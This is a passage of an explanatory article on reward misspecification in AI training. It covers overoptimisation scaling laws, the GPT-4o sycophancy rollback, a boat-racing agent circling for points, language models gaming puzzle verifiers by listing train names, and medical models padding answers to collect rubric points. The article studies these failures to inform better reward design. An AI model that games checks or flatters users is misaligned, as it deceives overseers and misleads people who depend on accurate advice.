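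In the original runs, comparisons continued throughout, so annotators could mark down an exploit once it appeared often enough, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting reward hacking. Most of the comparisons in their study came from a program that knew the real score, so human bias can't be the main reason for the loopholes. Human annotators also caused problems by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

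Fresh comparisons help repair a reward model only if the annotators notice what has gone wrong. An annotator can often spot an exploit in an Atari clip of under two seconds, but a confident false statement about a child's medicine is harder to catch.

### Where the true score peaks

To find out when training starts to do harm, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as the policy changes, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

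They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n involves no further training.

To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π

Here π₀ is the policy before optimisation, π is the policy afterwards, and the logarithm is natural. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. If every answer the new policy gives is twice as likely as it was before, the KL is log 2, or 0.69. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 4 answers gives a d of 0.8, and choosing from 1,000 gives 2.4.

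In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well, with the average score of the starting policy set to 0:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

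With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion answers, so the computation required is enough to protect a best-of-n user from the worst of the decline. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Its curve falls more gently, though, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

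Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held in an experiment with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at short distances, because its slope becomes infinite as the distance approaches zero.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less as optimisation continued. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't raise it at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

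They mainly blame the fall on answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length no longer goes with quality. One of their examples is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? These are some of the answers that a proxy selected as the number of candidates grew:

| Candidates | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
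| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 30 candidates, the proxy already ranks another answer above the right one. But the gold model is also wrong to score the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limit of their design, which captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. A policy trained on human comparisons is affected by both gaps, so the measured decline may understate the real one.

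### What later work has confirmed and changed

The pattern also appears well beyond the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also occurs with rewards that aren't learned. In a training run with medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

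In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under some mathematical conditions, the true score under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare the familiar rise and fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer can look for the best n and stop there, but only if they can measure true quality.

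An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Every number is wrong but the ranking is right, so picking the top answer does no harm. Errors cause trouble when they favour bad answers that optimisation is likely to reach.

The biggest addition concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

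√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may spend. Once K is well above log M, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing without more comparisons, and it risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only 0.7, so it justifies only a little more optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which rises only 40% over that range while the amount of data grows 500-fold. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and all their labels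 came from a model. Whether human comparisons give diminishing returns at the same rate remains untested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to the reward also went wrong in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, and also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

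OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

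Adding user feedback to the reward can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the primary signal alone. If the primary signal gets 70% of the weight and user feedback gets 30%, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.83.

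OpenAI offered this explanation only as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company hasn't reported an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

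Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision.

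OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback replaced the whole model, so it removed anything the update had improved along with the flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

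## Hand-written rewards in games and control tasks

Early work in reinforcement learning often used a game's score as the reward. The score is a ready-made point table, and the game's code continuously checks which items the player has met. An agent can therefore practise for days without an annotator, and researchers can compare its total with a human player's. For tasks such as steering a robot, researchers usually write the reward themselves as a short formula, like the one for the backflip.

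Some hand-written rewards, such as the score in Enduro, are so sparse that an agent acting at random almost never receives any. Researchers often respond by adding smaller rewards for progress towards the goal, a practice called reward shaping. This speeds up learning, but it also gives the agent a way to earn points without reaching the goal.

### A boat and a bicycle

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the company assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

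The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, so someone looking only at the benchmark would have thought it raced very well.

In the post, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also considered learning a common-sense reward from many similar games, but noted that if leaving the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, an agent could apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

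*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes an older case, in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars and shifting its weight. The only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. After about 500 falls on average, the agent could balance for 1,000 seconds.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the agent the harder task of balancing while riding to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent gained points on half of each lap and lost none on the other half, so every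 lap increased its score even though it finished where it had started.

### When the points cancel

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus can't cause this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

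Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent waits for it. The theorem is that a policy is best with this bonus if and only if it is best without it.

Suppose an agent starts in state A, can move to B and then to C, and from C can either step to the goal or go back to A. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for moving from A to B and 3 for moving from B to C. With γ = 1, going straight to the goal now earns 103 points. Doing one lap first earns 106 and doing two earns 109, so the agent can always earn more by doing another lap before going to the goal.

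Now replace those points with potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 0 for the goal. These are the bonuses for one lap, leaving out the cost of the steps:

| Move | Points for progress only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9, discounted to the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.70 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.16 |
| C to A | 0 | −6 | −4.86 |
| Whole lap | 6 | 0 | 0 |

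With γ = 1, the direct route earns 97 points, the same as without the bonus, and taking a lap first lowers the total to 94. In the last column, the move from B to C earns 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, which is discounted by a factor of 0.9 to 2.16 because it comes one step later.

The same cancellation happens on any route. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, with the same discount, so over a long run only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy that starts in the same place loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that this holds for near-best policies too. The cancellation depends on the γ in the formula. If a designer uses plain differences in potential while the agent discounts at 0.9, each lap earns a bonus of 0.84, because the drop in potential comes last and is discounted more than the gains.

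For the bicycle, the designer could use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Without discounting, the agent would then lose exactly as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back. The ideal potential for a state is the total reward the best policy could still collect from there, but finding that total requires solving the task, so designers use rough estimates.

The theorem doesn't help when the underlying reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, that reward was the game's own score, which gave points for hitting targets. If circling in the lagoon earns the most points, it remains the best policy after adding any potential-based bonus for progress. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies, and these would also preserve the circling.

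DeepMind (2020) instead treats the target points in the same case as a shaping reward and finishing the race as the real objective. On that view, the remedy is to reward the finish and replace the target points with a potential that rises along the course. But this only works once somebody has noticed that the score and the objective differ, which OpenAI had not done when it chose the benchmark.

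### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent, seeing what it does and adjusting the numbers. To study the results of this method, the researchers gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a simple game.

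The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step there is a 10% chance that it becomes thirsty. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants wrote the reward as a four-line table, with one line for each combination of hunger and thirst. A table with 1 point for each fed step and 0 for everything else would have worked with every available algorithm, yet 97% of participants used a more elaborate table.

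The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted table and checked whether it performed the task. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the tables passed. With the food and water in opposite corners only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had written a table that failed to describe the task. One of them submitted this:

| State | Points per step |
|---|---|
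| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

The best policy under this table is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the agent collects these points at every step. The table still looks like a sensible ranking of the four states. Most participants (83%) chose points by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that points add up over time. A potential-based bonus would have avoided the mistake. With a potential of 0.3 for not being thirsty and 0 for being thirsty, the agent gains about 0.3 by drinking and loses it when thirst returns, so it can't build up points by drinking repeatedly.

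Booth and colleagues also found that a table can suit one training method and fail with another. They ranked 5,196 four-line tables by how well agents performed the task when trained on them. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In another test, agents trained on one table with the DDQN algorithm spent 232,055 steps fed over 5,000 games, while agents trained on the same table with the A2C algorithm spent only 107.

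Many participants seem to have fitted their tables to their own set-up in this way. Of 22 who had tried several tables and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a table that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This finding is weaker than the one about invalid tables, because a table needed only about four extra fed steps per 200-step game to count as better. Both findings come from a single toy task, but they suggest that a change to a table tested on one agent may not have the same effect on another.

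Driving has no measure of success as obvious as the grid game's, because speed, safety, comfort, fuel and the law all count, and people weigh them differently. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving, ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 included shaping, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A car trained with a lane-change penalty loses points even when it changes lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers reviewed in detail used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

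The researchers also compared the total reward for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both totals, and in seven of those nine the car that crashed scored higher.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 points for a full trip, spread evenly over the distance, and subtracts 3 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, which is more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. Raising the penalty to 25 lowers the score for that crash to −20, below staying parked, but two successful trips make up for it. If each trip is 10 km long, a policy that crashes once every 25 km scores the same as one that never drives. Lowering that break-even rate to one crash per 100,000 completed trips would take a penalty of about a million points. People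 who choose weights by feel, on a scale from 1 to 10 or even 1 to 100, are unlikely to choose one that large.

By this measure, even the strictest of the nine published rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

A low crash penalty can have a purpose. If the penalty is very high from the start, an agent that can't yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty to its proper value as the driving improves.

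All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. That may be why the review found no loophole as obvious as the boat's, since a designer who sees a car going round in circles will change the reward. A flaw that makes a car crash too often is easier to overlook, because the car might just need more training. Anyone with the written reward can work out the totals in both comparisons on paper, without training a car. But only one of the ten papers included the full specification, and the reviewers got the rest by writing to the authors.

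### Rewards checked by a program

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from training language models on mathematics and coding problems, using a rubric with a single item that a program checks. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program can still pass a wrong answer if it tests too little.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, along with which ones go east, and must write a general rule such as "trains carrying a red car go east". A program checks only whether the rule sorts those trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers renamed every train and ran the same answer again, which makes a list fail but leaves a real rule working.

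GPT-5 used such a shortcut on 4 of 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The smallest model in the family, GPT-5 nano, used 368, about three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study. Shortcuts were much more common on the harder puzzles. Eight models that the researchers believed had no such training used none.

That comparison doesn't prove that the training was responsible. The researchers had to infer how OpenAI had trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models known to have had this kind of training used no shortcuts either. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. With the ordinary checker, the scores before and after renaming rose together until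 about step 250, then a gap opened that reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This small change to a written check removed the incentive to use the shortcut, but people had to read the answers and understand the trick before they could make it.

A weak checker doesn't always do this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 short programming tasks. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. In the main experiment, 2,821 answers passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% of these were wrong programs, and most of the others reflected flaws in the tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Yet after 400 steps, the models trained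 on the larger set were only 0.2 points ahead on new tasks.

The share of wrong programs that received a reward stayed about the same from the first training steps onward, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. Untrained models made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models a new way to pass them. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests helps on only one task, whereas listing the trains works on every puzzle. That could explain why the two studies got different results, although Zhang's models were also much smaller, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

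Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several kinds of faulty checker on a task where they could calculate the true score exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request on the basis of ten features, and the model has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out the right features for each one. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps:

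| What the checker rewarded | True score at the start | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right features and no others | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.731 | 0.714 |

The checker in the middle row did not deduct points for irrelevant features, so the model learned to name about eight when as few as three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94 while the explanations got worse. With the checker in the last row, the model almost always got the decision right from the start, so all its answers earned the same reward and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

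Arunkumar and colleagues could detect both weaknesses before training. They took pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker scored the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. The checker that ignored irrelevant features got 21% of the pairs wrong, and the one that looked only at the decision got 50%, no better than chance. Together with the direction of the errors and a short trial run, these error rates predicted the kind of failure but were less useful for predicting its size. In all ten repeat runs, a model rewarded for "enough features" ended with a lower true score than one trained with the exact checker, but the gap varied, and five pre-planned attempts to explain the variation were inconclusive.

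## When easy points make up for a missed essential

A point table can mislead training even if its items are sensible and the grader judges each one correctly. When points are added together, an answer can make up for a missing essential by collecting easier points elsewhere. Any weighted sum allows this effect, called compensation.

Suppose a rubric for an urgent medical question gives 3 points for triage, which means telling the patient how soon they need care and where to get it, and 1 point for each of seven pieces of advice. An answer with all the advice but no triage scores 0.7, while an answer with triage and three pieces of advice scores 0.6. Training would favour the first answer, even though a patient who needs an ambulance is better off with the second.

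One possible repair is an all-or-nothing group, which earns its points only if the answer meets every item in it. Put triage and the two urgent items in one group worth 5, and the other five pieces of advice in another group worth 5. A veto is stricter, because missing one named item wipes out the whole score. The three rules give these results:

| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups | Veto on triage |
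|---|---|---|---|
| All seven pieces of advice, no triage | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Triage, both urgent items, one other | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Triage, one urgent item, two others | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Grouping removes the advantage of the answer without triage, so the top two answers now tie. The answer in the bottom row does worse than before. It gets the triage right but misses one urgent item, and ends up below an answer with no triage.

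The designer could instead keep the sum and raise the weight of triage. If triage is worth more than 4 points, triage with three pieces of advice outscores all seven pieces without it. If it is worth more than 7, triage alone outscores any amount of advice. But at 8 points the maximum score is 15, so each piece of advice falls from a tenth of the maximum to a fifteenth.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

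*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether a model learns during training to make up for missed essentials with easy points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical prompts whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 items. In each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and an AI grader checked every item. The reward was the usual weighted sum. They ran each version of the training three times.

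They then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways, both out of 100. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own detailed items, and published work usually reports this figure. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of items that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These items test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

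Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness also fell by more than half, from 62.5 to 29.5.

After training, the 4B model wrote about four times as much as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case. One was that the referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

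The untrained model was not a good medical adviser, because its short, cautious answers left out most of what the coverage items required. Still, AI graders that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, chose the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of the pairs where the grader had a clear preference, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%. No physician read the new answers, but in a separate check on older ones, DeepSeek agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is full agreement).

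### Testing other explanations

The researchers changed one part of the training at a time. These are averages over three runs, except for the untrained model:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
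| Weighted sum, critical items tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same items, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this run alone doesn't rule out length as the cause. The run with one overall mark is better evidence against that explanation, because its answers were much longer than the shortened ones and scored almost 10 points higher.

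Tripling the weight of critical items didn't help either. Only 13.5% of the items counted as critical, so if all items began with equal weights, the critical ones would still have held less than 40% of the points after tripling. Most of the points would have remained on other items.

The strong KL penalty, which penalizes moving the policy away from its starting point, restored most of the lost appropriateness, but it did so by keeping the model from learning much, and coverage rose by less than 2 points. Weaker penalties lowered coverage without restoring appropriateness.

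The choice of grader affects how much appropriateness falls more than whether it falls. When scored by a grader from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness still fell, but by 8 points instead of 28. GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek also ranked eleven models in nearly the same order.

The most awkward comparison for all the reinforcement learning runs is with a model trained to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubrics, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. This model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage. The collapse therefore came from training against the summed score for hundreds of steps, not from using a rubric to pick good answers. Imitation did lower performance outside medical advice, though, including a drop of about 5 points on a test of graduate-level science questions.

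### Finding the incentive before training

A developer can see part of the problem without training anything. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them in ways that resembled what trained models do, and measured how the reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
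| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, removing an answer's most important recommendation and adding a passing mention of one more item could raise its score by about 6 points. The rewording row shows how much the reward changes when the substance stays the same, and deleting the key recommendation lowers the reward by a similar amount.

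Grouping the items without changing their wording stopped answers from earning points for naming things, but deleting the key recommendation still barely lowered their scores. This is probably because many answers had already failed the group containing that recommendation and had no points left to lose there.

### How groups change the reward

ProRubric, the study's own method, uses an AI model to sort each rubric's items into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes an answer fail the group whatever else the answer contains. During training, the grader gives one verdict per group, and a group's weight is the sum of its items' weights.

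Grouping changes how much the policy gains by improving on a single item. If the answer meets each item independently of the others, then

gain per unit of probability = (group weight / total weight) × chance of meeting every other item in the group

In the triage example, raising the chance of correct triage by 10 percentage points adds 0.03 to the average weighted sum. With the group worth 5, the gain depends on how often the policy meets the two urgent items. If it meets each 90% of the time, the gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.04. If it meets each only half the time, the gain is about 0.01. Grouping therefore rewards better triage more than the weighted sum does when the policy is nearly competent, but less when it is weak.

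Points still add up across groups, so compensation can continue there. One training prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 items into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognises the emergency | 59 |
| Explains the possible causes | 118 |
| Describes the expected tests | 36 |
| Communicates clearly | 20 |

An answer that fails to send this person for urgent care but passes the other three groups scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25. The group of possible causes has twice the weight of the emergency group because the weights of its items add up to more, so its weight is a poor guide to its importance to the patient.

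This probably helps explain why ProRubric stayed 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers also point to the addition across groups, which still rewards extra material. They repeated the training and checked it every 50 steps. By the first check, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 under the weighted sum but was still 50.3 under ProRubric. Grouping slowed the decline but did not stop it, and appropriateness under ProRubric had fallen to 35.3 by the end.

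All-or-nothing groups are not clearly the best repair. Giving the whole list one overall mark recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost, while grouping the same items, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9. The gap was wider with the 8B model, at about 48 for the overall mark and 41 for the groups. A version of ProRubric with partial credit inside each group did about as well as the strict version. In all the successful versions, no item is rewarded separately.

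A missing item also contributed to the problem. Adding one line to the summed rubrics, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as word-for-word grouping did. This fits the view of Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) that such reversals come from rubrics that omit important failures. But the new line closely resembles the physicians' items, so some of the gain may reflect training for the test. Adding the line to ProRubric as well gave 43.1, which suggests that better items and better aggregation each help.

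The damage also depended on the subject. On a separate test with the same four general items in every domain, training on weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Merely naming an item gained the most points under the medical rubrics. Science items often required a full derivation, so naming them gained no points, although longer answers still scored higher. The graders disagreed about whether those longer science answers were worse. DeepSeek chose the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna mostly chose the untrained model's. The improvement in writing remains unexplained.

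### Falls in figure skating

Figure skating has used additive scoring in international competition for more than twenty years. The International Skating Union (ISU), its governing body, gives each jump, spin and step sequence a base value. Judges then grade how well the skater performed it, from −5 to +5. In singles, each grade above or below zero adds or subtracts 10% of the base value, and a fall loses the skater another point.

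The ISU score card *Judges Details per Skater Junior Women Free Skating* (September 2026) includes several falls on a triple flip. A fully rotated one scored 2.65, half its base value of 5.30, or 1.65 after the one-point deduction for the fall. A clean double Axel, an easier jump, earned 4.34 on the same card.

A skater can score more by falling on a much harder jump than by making a smaller mistake on an easier one. The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater Men Free Skating* (2025) shows that Yuma Kagiyama earned 4.70 points, after the deduction, for a quadruple toe loop he fell on, and 4.24 for a flawed triple flip without a fall. His clean triple Lutz earned 7.84.

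Skating officials once set much more generous terms for a fall. Under the 2017/18 scale in the ISU's *Communication No. 2089*, the worst grade took only 4.0 points from a quadruple Lutz worth 13.6. The base value is now 11.50, as the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater Junior Men Free Skating* (2026) records, and the worst grade removes half of it. These are the totals for fully rotated jumps, including the deduction for a fall:

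| Jump | 2017/18 | 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruple Lutz with a fall | 8.60 | 4.75 |
| Triple Lutz, neutral grade | 6.00 | 5.90 |
| Triple Lutz, best possible grade | 8.10 | 8.85 |

In the 2017/18 season, a skater who fell on a quadruple Lutz earned more points than one who performed the best possible triple Lutz. Now even an ordinary triple Lutz earns more points than a quadruple Lutz with a fall.

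The ISU has also lowered the relative value of jumps by raising the values of other items. Between the 2025 and 2026 cards, the most difficult grade of combination spin went from 3.50 to 4.20 and the choreographic sequence from 3.00 to 3.50, while jumps listed on both cards kept their values.

Skaters can still make up for a failed element with points from another. The top-scoring skater on the junior women's card fell on an under-rotated triple flip but landed a quadruple toe loop for 12.21 points. In that part of the competition, she beat a skater who didn't fall by 135.56 to 132.41, though the two had almost identical marks for overall presentation and skating skills.

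The rules treat some errors more strictly. According to U.S. Figure Skating's *Changes and clarifications for GOE and Program Components for season 2025/26*, a judge marking a jump with a fall or a two-footed landing can't start above +2, however good the rest of it was. The short programme, where skaters have to perform a set list of elements, also has a veto. Under the junior pairs requirements listed by Ice Skating Australia (2026), a jump with too few revolutions receives no value. In the longer free skate, by contrast, the top-scoring junior woman's under-rotated flip kept 80% of its base value before the judges marked it down for the fall.

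### When to use a veto

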